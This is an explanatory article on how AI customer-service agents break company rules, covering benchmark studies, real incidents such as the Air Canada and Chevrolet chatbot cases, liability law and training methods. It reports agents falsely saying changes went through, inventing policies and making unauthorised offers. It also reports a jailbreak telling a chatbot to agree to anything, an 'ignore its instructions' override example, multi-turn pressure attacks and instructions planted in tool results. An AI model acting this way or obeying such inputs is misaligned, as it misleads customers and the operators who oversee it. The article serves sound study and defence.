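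A language model then checked the transcripts for breaches of four rules: make no unauthorised changes, use the correct amounts, check customers' identities, and don't give in to customers who try to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. The share of tasks without a breach ranged from 67% to 99%. The most accurate agent failed about 17% of its runs but broke one of these rules in only about 2% of tasks, so many failed tasks probably involve no such breach. Some successful tasks do involve one, which scoring by final state can't detect.

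### Correct results reached the wrong way

An identity check may not change the booking database. If the airline's chatbot skips the check and the customer happens to be genuine, the database still ends up in the correct state and the task counts as a success.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had GPT-5 read the transcripts. The judge made four comparisons:

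- the agent's actions with the company policy
- its statements about the policy with the policy itself
- what it claimed to have done with its actual tool calls
- the data it gave the customer with what the tools had returned

It also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and setting, between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one of these faults. GPT-5's ordinary pass^4 was 58% in the shop and 44% at the airline. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without these faults, no model's pass^4 exceeded 24%.

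These figures probably overstate how often the agents broke company rules, because they include unanswered questions, which are poor service but seldom violate a policy. GPT-5 was also the only judge, and it judged its own conversations as well as the other two models'. But Cao and colleagues read 131 of the flagged cases themselves. They found that Mistral's errors were mostly false statements about policy or data, like the refund rule an airline's chatbot invented, while GPT-5's were spread more evenly across types of error.

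*Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives an even higher figure for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 conversations where it earned a perfect score on τ²-bench. One rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke it in 128 of 140 conversations, so that rule alone could account for most of the 83%. A customer would hardly notice that breach, but a skipped confirmation could cost them money, so an operator that counts hidden breaches needs to count the two kinds separately.

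### Procedures taken from real support calls

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Dialpad, which sells business telephone and support software, built from procedures that human staff follow. The researchers started with about 350,000 transcripts from ten industries. They used a language model to extract the steps that staff took, grouped similar procedures and wrote instructions for them. After experts checked the results, 80 procedures remained. The researchers turned these into 500 scenarios with simulated customers and imitation versions of Dialpad's tools, and tested 17 models.

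A rule-based program checked that the agent in each conversation had called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. Five language models then judged the conversation separately. To pass, a conversation had to reach a proper outcome, score at least 4 out of 5 for following the procedure and for respecting its limits, contain no invented actions, and pass the rule-based check.

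| Model | Rule-based check | Strictest judge (GPT-5.5) | Most lenient judge (Gemma-4-31B) | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.4% | 25.0% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 21.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 10.8% |

GPT-5.4 ranked first with every judge, but on average the judges passed fewer than half of its conversations. The rule-based check can reveal little, since Ministral-8B called the right tools more often than GPT-5 did and still failed almost nine conversations in ten. GPT-5.4 seems to have missed or mishandled steps far more often than it did something forbidden, because the judges gave it an average of 3.51 out of 5 for following the procedure and 4.68 for respecting limits.

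The judges often disagreed about individual conversations. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 84% of the time, but most conversations failed, so even judges that guessed would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There were no human verdicts to check the judges against, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

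The way Laskar and colleagues chose the scenarios also affects the scores. GPT-5.5 first attempted 1,800 candidates, Claude Opus 4.5 rated its conversations, and the researchers kept 500 that GPT-5.5 had completed. This removed scenarios that no chatbot could finish, but also those that were too hard for GPT-5.5, and it may have favoured the closely related GPT-5.4. But the researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may have lowered their scores. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were already available when the study came out in October 2026, so 45% isn't the current limit.

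### Complaints and goodwill payments

Complaints often leave the agent some discretion, unlike refund rules, which may have a single correct answer. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use that discretion. Its benchmark, ServiceBench, has 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and transport or delivery firms. The agent could offer up to $200 per case in goodwill payments, on top of any refund the company owed. It began with only the company's record and an opening complaint, and a simulated customer revealed the rest during the conversation.

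Many agents offered money before gathering the relevant facts. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed only about 19% of those facts. GPT-4o mini did so in about 63% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. In airline complaints, the average offer was $97 from Qwen3-32B, $91 from GPT-5 and $26 from Llama 3.3 70B. These averages are well below the limit, but individual offers may have exceeded it.

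Agents that offered more compensation did not necessarily handle complaints better. GPT-5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it conducted the process and how fair the outcome was. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 while offering 15% less compensation. The agents generally scored better on outcomes than on treatment or process, which is consistent with a habit of settling complaints before understanding them. Many of these early offers might have been violations under the τ²-bench airline policy, which forbids compensation unless the customer asks for it. ServiceBench permitted them, so the operator broke no rule but paid compensation for conversations that were handled less well.

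The models recognised serious complaints, and most offered more money for them. They had more trouble managing the conversation, often failing to ask passive customers for necessary information and tending to give way to aggressive ones. When Ng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a written procedure, its average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92. Adding examples of past cases to the procedure reduced the gain, perhaps because the model had difficulty reconciling them with the general instructions. Training raised the small Qwen3-8B's score from 2.95 to 3.58 and lowered its average offer from $86 to $45.

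All these scores depend on a model's judgement. Ng and colleagues tried four models as judges, and each favoured agents from its own model family, though their rankings were broadly similar. The scenarios left out full company policies and working tools, so they tested how an agent negotiated, not whether it could carry out what it promised.

### Agents that serve employees

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models, tested in October 2026, but its agents mostly take requests from a company's employees, not its customers. The test ran on Era by Eon, a commercial product that simulates a company's business software. Each of 19 models attempted 41 tasks three times, and each task had a feature that could lead the agent into misconduct, such as a false note in a customer's ticket. Software flagged suspicious runs,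 and a person made the final decision on each. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The four best models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Amazon's Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, broke rules in 22% to 24% of their runs. The most common violation was a false claim, typically telling a customer or colleague that a change had gone through when the system had refused it. Rates varied widely between kinds of work. On refunds and order support, Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, though their overall rates were similar. Nova Pro had few violations partly because it did little; it completed the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs. Since every task contained a trap or tested for excessive caution, these rates don't estimate how often such agents misbehave in ordinary work.

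### Simulated customers and real ones

In the τ-bench family, the Dialpad study and ServiceBench, a language model plays the customer. It can spoil a test by departing from its instructions, for example by inventing a date of birth that the identity check then rejects. This seems to be rare in the bank setting, where Shi and colleagues had annotators read 194 conversations and found only four with an error serious enough to prevent success. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well simulated users follow their instructions, separately from the agent, but doesn't measure whether they behave like people.

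*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and varied less. They gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably than people did. Agents are more likely to make mistakes when customers pressure them or give facts late, so testing with cooperative simulated users could hide weaknesses that real customers would expose.

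Tests with simulated users can also underestimate an agent's performance. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out τ-bench's shop tasks. Compared with tests using these people, tests with simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones, so an operator can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's score. Simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An operator with many such customers has particular reason to test its chatbot with real people before launch.

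## Failures with real customers and who is liable

Tests with simulated customers measure failure rates, but few comparable figures exist for real customers. Companies rarely publish them (the bank that reported an error rate for its support chatbot is an exception), and the cases that reach the press are a skewed sample. Customers complain publicly when a mistake costs them money or produces a screenshot worth sharing. They may never learn of the mistake if they accept a wrong refusal, and they have little reason to report a refund they got by mistake. The six cases below are therefore examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

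### Invented company policy

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers but did not accept applications for them after the trip. Its support chatbot, however, told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply included a link to the airline's bereavement page, which gave the correct rule.

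Moffatt bought full-fare tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

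The decision doesn't establish that a language model made up the policy, though people often cite the case as an example of this. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy fabricated in an article about AI systems that fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible answers. But Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the wrong answer in advance, in which case a fully hand-written chatbot would have given it too. Whatever the technology, the chatbot followed the right path, answering the question Moffatt had asked and linking to the right page, but it stated the policy incorrectly.

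In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, invented a company policy. Some subscribers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed to ask why, the agent, called Sam, replied falsely that each subscription covered only one device. Other subscribers read about the reply online and believed it. Some said they would cancel, and the company lost customers. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly and said that the company had refunded the customer who had emailed and would label AI-written support emails.

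### Unauthorised promises

In 2026 a chatbot at the car dealership BMW Toronto offered a customer about $7,000 more for his car than the dealership was willing to pay. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) summarises the original report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC News. The customer, Zach Giacomelli, wanted to sell back his 2021 BMW, which needed an expensive repair. The chatbot, which he didn't know was a chatbot, called itself "Quinn". It texted him questions about the car, offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars and arranged a meeting for that afternoon. A salesperson then called to say that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most.

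The offer was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. The dealership's sales manager said that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the debt as the price the dealership would pay. That error affected the rest of the conversation. Besides stating the wrong price, Quinn booked an appointment to complete a purchase on terms the dealership had not approved. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an employee spotted the problem afterwards. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after CBC News got in touch.

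In December 2023, Chris Bakke deliberately caused a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to fail. The dealership, in Watsonville, California, used the chatbot, which was built on ChatGPT, to answer car buyers' questions on its site. Bakke instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership took the chatbot down and did not sell Bakke the car. The only damage was a false promise, because the chatbot had no tool for selling cars.

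### Off-topic and offensive replies

The delivery company DPD used a chatbot to help British customers with their parcels. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp asked it about a missing parcel. The chatbot couldn't find the parcel, connect him to a person or give him a phone number. Beauchamp then experimented with it, and at his request it swore and wrote a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

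DPD's chatbot had already failed Beauchamp before the swearing and the poem that made the news, because it could neither help him nor pass him to someone who could. A filter for bad language would have prevented the publicity, but it would not have helped him get his parcel.

### Wrong legal information

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners easily check the city's rules, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot that was caught telling businesses* (2026). Two newsrooms, The Markup and The City, tested it in 2024 and found that some of its advice would have led businesses to break the law. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business* reports that the chatbot suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants who use Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, told businesses they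 could refuse cash, and got the minimum wage wrong.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) reports that the city improved some of the chatbot's answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The city also seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would take. The warning left business owners with little reason to use a chatbot whose purpose was to explain the rules. Futurism's *Fight City Hall* reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who inherited the chatbot from the previous administration, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

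MyCity's errors were all wrong statements. Reporters found them by testing the chatbot, and those tests don't show whether any business acted on what it said.

### Who is responsible for what a chatbot tells customers

*Moffatt* is still the case lawyers turn to. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) cite it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* when they ask whether a South African company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision from one Canadian province and doesn't bind other courts, in Canada or elsewhere, so its influence depends on how convincing its reasoning is.

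Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. **The company owed the customer a duty of care.** Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. **The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.** The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot.
3. **The company was negligent.** Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
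4. **The customer reasonably relied on the statement.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. **The customer lost money as a result.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the company was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another.

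The decision leaves operators more room to defend themselves than its reputation suggests. Air Canada argued that its tariff, the contract with its passengers, protected it, but never submitted the relevant terms, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether such terms could protect an operator. The standard was also reasonable care, not perfect accuracy, and Rivers mentioned no evidence from the airline about how it had built or checked the chatbot. An operator with testing records and a clear warning beside the chat window would have a stronger case, although a court might still find it unreasonable to expect customers to doubt an official answer.

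The same test would give different results in the other cases. Bakke could hardly claim to have relied on a promise he had dictated himself. Giacomelli's best argument was that he had a contract, but he had responded with a slightly higher counteroffer, which usually ends the original offer under ordinary contract law. Edelstein reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC News still thought it reasonable for Giacomelli to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to settle it. Quinn's mistake in arranging the meeting therefore strengthened the customer's position more than the wrong number alone would have. No court ruled on this because the dealership conceded first.

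### The right to reach a person

Recent customer-service rules deal mainly with the problem Beauchamp had before the poem, a chatbot that can't help and that the customer can't get past. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls this "chatbot purgatory" and says it can be especially harmful to people who need help with disputed debts or healthcare. The Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in keeping people in customer-service jobs, backed the bill under discussion.

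Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Three weeks after the signing, New York City proposed its own rules, described in Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) and Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026).

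| | California's law | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Those with more than $500 million a year in US revenue | Any that do business in the city |
| Telling customers they are dealing with a machine | Required if a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Required at the start of every conversation |
| Reaching a person | A good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give an appointment within one business day | A single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue, or an alternative if staff are unavailable or the queue is too long |
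| Wrong answers | No rule | Can count as a deceptive trade practice |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each later violation |

California's 15-minute limit applies only during business hours, and a company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. The limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. Credit reporting agencies and some telephone and water companies are exempt, as are hospitals when they communicate about care and billing. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it.

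The law also doesn't make a company responsible for what its chatbot tells people. But it leaves duties under other laws in place, so a Californian in Moffatt's position could still bring a claim for misrepresentation. If the invented airline were large enough, it would have to let a customer ask for a human agent after the chatbot refused a refund, though it wouldn't have to let the agent approve the refund.

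New York's proposal covers more businesses and more kinds of failure. It would apply to any system in which technology does all or nearly all of the communicating, including old telephone menus without AI. It would be a deceptive and unconscionable practice for a business to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem. Giving them irrelevant or wrong information would also count, though it is less clear whether a single wrong answer like Air Canada's would be enough.

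If a business offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule unless it proved otherwise. When no one was available, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, such as a contact form or a callback with a stated response time. Brinsa quotes an anonymous public comment from a pharmacy customer who would have been satisfied with a voicemail inbox. The customer had returned a missed call from the pharmacy and spent more than four minutes shouting at an automated system just to leave a message.

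The city set a public hearing for 19 November 2026. Samuel Levine, the city's consumer protection commissioner, said that the starting date would depend on how many comments arrived and that companies would then get time to adapt.

The proposal could also produce some of the missing figures on failures. Brinsa notes that many companies judge a chatbot by the share of conversations that never reach an employee, so a customer who gives up in frustration counts as a success. According to a summary on his site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, businesses would have to count conversations resolved without a transfer and conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Many returning customers would suggest that first answers often fail. The logs would also record whether a customer reached a person or only a queue, but not whether that person fixed the problem.

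## Teaching the model the rules by prompt and by training

An operator can put the company's rules in a language model's system prompt or train the model on examples until it tends to follow them. Either way, compliance depends on the model, because no other software blocks a wrong step.

### Writing the policy into the system prompt

Developers usually put a company policy in the prompt as a list of rules in ordinary prose. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (Garg, Sharma and Singla, 2024) includes an example with eight numbered rules for a bank's customer-care agent. One requires the agent to ask what type of account the customer has without demanding personal data. An agent with tools also receives a description of each tool.

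Suppose the invented airline's first draft of its refund rule reads:

> Refund customers who are eligible under our cancellation policy.

The model has to guess which cancellations qualify, and it may take the customer's word for who cancelled. A more precise version names the tools, sets the threshold and covers an exception:

> Before calling issue_refund, call get_booking. Refund only if cancelled_by is "airline", or if cancelled_at is no more than 24 hours after booked_at. Rely on these fields even if the customer disagrees. If the airline moved the flight by three hours or more and nobody has cancelled, do not refund; call transfer_to_staff. State the amount and wait for a yes before calling issue_refund.

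The new wording settles the case of the flight moved by nine hours, which the original rule left open. It also makes transcripts easier to check, because each condition matches a field in the booking record. The rule works only if get_booking returns those fields. Marking steps as MUST or SHOULD can improve adherence further.

### Ranking the operator above the customer

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models often gave the operator's rules and the user's messages the same priority, which let users override the operator. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the operator's system message first, the user's message second and text returned by tools last.

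In "The Instruction Hierarchy," researchers trained a model to accept compatible instructions by splitting up requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placing the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model had to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one of the paper's examples of a conflict, a user tells a car-sales chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, much as Bakke did at the Chevrolet dealership.

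The trained model was 63% better at keeping its system prompt secret. It was also over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a level. In the scheme that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe, OpenAI's own system message ranks above the operator's "developer" message, which ranks above the user and the tools. The model should start with all possible replies and go down the levels in order:

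Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed after that level. If an airline customer asks for replies in Spanish, some permitted replies are in Spanish, so the model should comply. If the customer tells the model to pay without asking for confirmation, no permitted reply does that, so the model should ignore the instruction.

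Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on this by reinforcement learning. A second model wrote a message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break its instructions, tested it and revised it, and a short program scored GPT-5 Mini's final reply. They kept the tasks simple, such as never revealing a PIN, so that a failure would come from prioritizing the wrong instruction rather than from the difficulty of the task. Some requests looked forbidden but were harmless, and refusing those counted as a failure.

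The model's score on conflicts between operator and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, so it still failed in about one conflict in twenty. It did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

Ranking instructions solves only part of an operator's problem. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates deciding which instruction prevails from carrying it out. A model that ranks the airline's rule first may still miscount the 24 hours. Ranking also doesn't help when a customer falsely claims that the airline cancelled a flight, because the claim isn't a competing instruction.

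The levels can also fit a business badly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they depend on a few message labels that developers fix during training. If the airline's fraud team writes "do not refund this card" in a booking record, the model receives the instruction in a tool result, which ranks below the customer's demand for a refund. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a level for user-specific settings, but tool results still rank last.

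### Custom policies under pressure

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow a company's own rules when a user keeps trying to get round them. The Nvidia team used GPT-4.1 to write 300 policies, ten for each of 30 industries. The policies go beyond the general safety rules that developers train into every model. For example, an education company might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays, which most chatbots do readily. The researchers kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone and put each policy in the system prompt. The models had no tools.

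In the simplest test, the user asked directly for something prohibited. In another, the user asked two to four permitted questions first. In the hardest, one model planned up to five strategies for breaking each rule, and another carried out each strategy over up to seven turns, starting with harmless questions and adapting to the replies. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table counts only those that scored 5, which were clear violations.

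| Model | Direct request, no policy in the prompt | Direct request, with policy | After permitted questions, with policy | Adaptive pressure, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
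| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

The prompt worked well against direct requests. Lengthening the conversation with a few ordinary questions beforehand made little difference, except to Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive pressure was far more effective at breaking compliance. Role-play and requests for mock documents were among the strategies that worked best against GPT-4o. The two OpenAI models, which had received hierarchy training, did best, though GPT-4o mini was barely ahead of Llama-3.3-70B.

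The last column overstates the jump because it counts a rule as broken if any of five strategies succeeded, giving each model up to 35 chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of error, Llama-3.1-8B would fail at least once in 35 replies about 75% of the time, close to the 76.8% in the table. The same calculation gives only 7% for GPT-4o, so the pressure must have caused most of its 25.1% failure rate.

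The judge was also imperfect. Two people who checked a small sample of GPT-4o's conversations agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.73) than with the judge (0.51). All six models are now old, and the attacks were more persistent than most customers would be. Even so, an operator can expect a prompt to work much better against a customer who asks once than against one who keeps trying.

### Why long rule lists strain compliance

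Operators tend to add a rule to the prompt after each mistake. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules to follow in a single reply. The rules included word counts, forbidden words and exact opening text. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that obeyed them all. Changing the layout of the rules didn't help. Moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

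Small error rates compound across rules as they do across steps. A model that obeys each rule 95% of the time would obey every rule on a list of 10 in 60% of its replies, and every rule on a list of 80 in less than 2%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) likewise found that models followed most individual rules but satisfied the whole list less often as it grew.

Each rule also seems to get harder to follow as the list grows. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimated the effect of the number of rules separately from factors such as the length of the text. Compliance began to decline with the first added rules and kept declining up to 128 rules. Each doubling of the list lowered compliance by about the same amount on the fitted scale.

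Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that growing tension and conflict between instructions helped explain the decline. At the airline, one rule might limit replies to 40 words while another requires the chatbot to state the amount, the card and the waiting time and then ask for confirmation. The IBM researchers built a tool that scores such conflicts so that developers can see how much a new rule will hurt the model's performance.

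Eliav's rules all applied to every reply, whereas most rules in a company policy apply only to certain cases. So a model given an 80-rule refund policy won't necessarily fail every time. For procedures, the number of steps that depend on earlier steps may matter more than the number of rules. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) identifies this as a main cause of failure. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tested agent instructions averaging 1,723 words, suggests splitting a long task into parts with shorter instructions. The airline could give the model its baggage rules only when the customer asks about baggage.

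### Training on good and bad conversations

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The simplest method is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. The trainer shows the model a correct conversation up to some point and adjusts the weights to make the correct next step more likely.

The conversations can come from human staff or simulations. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes APIGen-MT, a system that simulates conversations in τ-bench's airline and shop settings. A review committee and trial runs check each planned task before a simulated customer and agent act it out.

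If the airline's staff often gave in to angry customers, a model that imitated them would learn to give in too. Preference training also shows the model bad replies to avoid. Garg and colleagues took 880 invented customer-care conversations and, for each reply that followed the rules, had GPT-4 write an alternative that broke them. In one pair, a customer asks why the bank has charged a monthly fee. The good reply asks for the account type, while the bad one also asks for the last four digits of the customer's social security number.

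One common form of preference training minimises

−log σ(β(Δgood − Δbad))

where Δ is how much the log-probability of a reply has risen since training began, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model improves its score by making the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. Garg and colleagues used a variant of this on a small model from Mistral. Its adherence score rose from 70.4% after imitation alone to 76.9%, and its replies sounded more natural, but it invented slightly more information.

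In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program based on a written policy to choose the bad examples. Qwen3-8B attempted simulated banking, travel and office tasks many times, with an attacker's instructions planted in the tool results, and the program checked every tool call. Successful runs with no forbidden call became good examples, while runs with a forbidden call were cut off just after it and used as bad examples.

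Before training, 37.2% of test runs contained a forbidden call. Training the model to imitate the good runs reduced this to 28.8%, and preference training reduced it to 10.3%. When Yu used failed runs that broke no rule as the bad examples, the figure was still 31.9%, so the training needed examples of violations.

The overall success rate didn't fall, but on travel tasks that required a change, such as a booking, one trained version's success rate went from 64.3% to zero. An airline that counted only violations would have rated that version an improvement.

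### Practising in a simulated service

In reinforcement learning, the model holds its own conversations with a simulated customer and learns from the scores they earn. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used this method at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. They built simulated customers from profiles in anonymised service records and let the agent handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food. It could offer vouchers, but in no more than 30% of conversations overall. The reward for each turn was roughly

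customer's final satisfaction + score for following service rules − λ if the agent offered a voucher

During training, software raised λ when the voucher rate went above 30% and lowered it when the rate fell below that, so developers didn't have to guess the right penalty.

With the more difficult customers, four large models that received only a prompt offered vouchers in 70% to 93% of conversations. Two smaller Qwen models offered them in 42% and 45% of conversations when trained by imitation, and in 31% and 27.5% when trained by reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen model also raised customer satisfaction from 2.15 to 3.05 out of 5, though the customers were simulated.

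The comparison is a little unfair to the prompted models, which handled one conversation at a time without access to the overall rate. The cap also limits only the average, so an agent could keep to 30% and still give vouchers to the wrong customers. This method therefore suits a budget better than a rule such as the airline's eligibility test.

Reinforcement learning can also improve how an agent refuses a request. In a case from *EIBench* (2026), a customer demanded a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit, and threatened to leave bad reviews. Before this training, the model repeated the policy at every turn and made the customer angrier. Afterward, it acknowledged the customer's frustration, asked what was wrong and offered a fix that the policy allowed.

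Reinforcement learning has trouble with tasks the model never completes. A common version scores each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same task. If they all fail, no attempt scores better than the others and the model learns nothing. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, solved this by using a model to correct a failed attempt at the step where it went wrong. That model had access to the scoring criteria, but a check rejected corrections that revealed them.

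Ordinary reinforcement learning left Qwen3-8B's success rate on τ²-bench's telephone tasks unchanged at 36.8%, while training with corrected attempts raised it to 61.4%. In a typical failure, the model itself kept trying to change a setting on the customer's phone.

### Training for procedures the model has never seen

All these methods risk teaching a model one company's rules, which then change. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues' October 2026 debt-collection study tried to train a model once to follow procedures it had never seen. Every creditor writes its own procedure for applying the law and revises that procedure from time to time. Creditors also keep their customers' data on their own computers, so the researchers needed a model small enough for one 40 GB processor.

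Each procedure is a single structured document called a FlowSpec. A typical one contains 15 states, 7 tools and 57 approved sentences. Each state lists what the agent may say, which tools it must call and where the conversation goes after each thing the customer might do. Tools also have conditions. For example, the agent can look up an account only once per call, only after the person on the phone has confirmed their name, and must do so before disclosing the balance.

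The model picks numbered entries from the approved list instead of writing its own sentences, and software fills in details such as the amount owed. Legally required disclosures are entries the model must choose, and it cannot make threats because no entry contains one. The model can still choose the wrong entry or skip a step, which the training is meant to prevent.

The researchers started with eight base procedures, four for debt collection and the rest for calls such as appointment reminders and delivery notices. A program made 340 variations by changing details such as tool names, whether the identity check comes first, and how often the agent may ask for payment. Another program wrote the agent's side of the training conversations without a language model, following each procedure step by step, while the customer's side took varied routes through it. After the researchers removed conversations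 that broke a rule, 2,506 remained for training.

They renumbered and shuffled the approved sentences in every conversation, so the model couldn't memorise that sentence 12 was the greeting. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B by imitation, which took about five hours on one processor.

To test whether the skill transferred, the researchers held out one base procedure and all its variations. Holding out only one variation would have shown little about transfer, because the model would have trained on close relatives of it. The test had 43 scenarios from four unseen procedures, three of them related to procedures in the training set.

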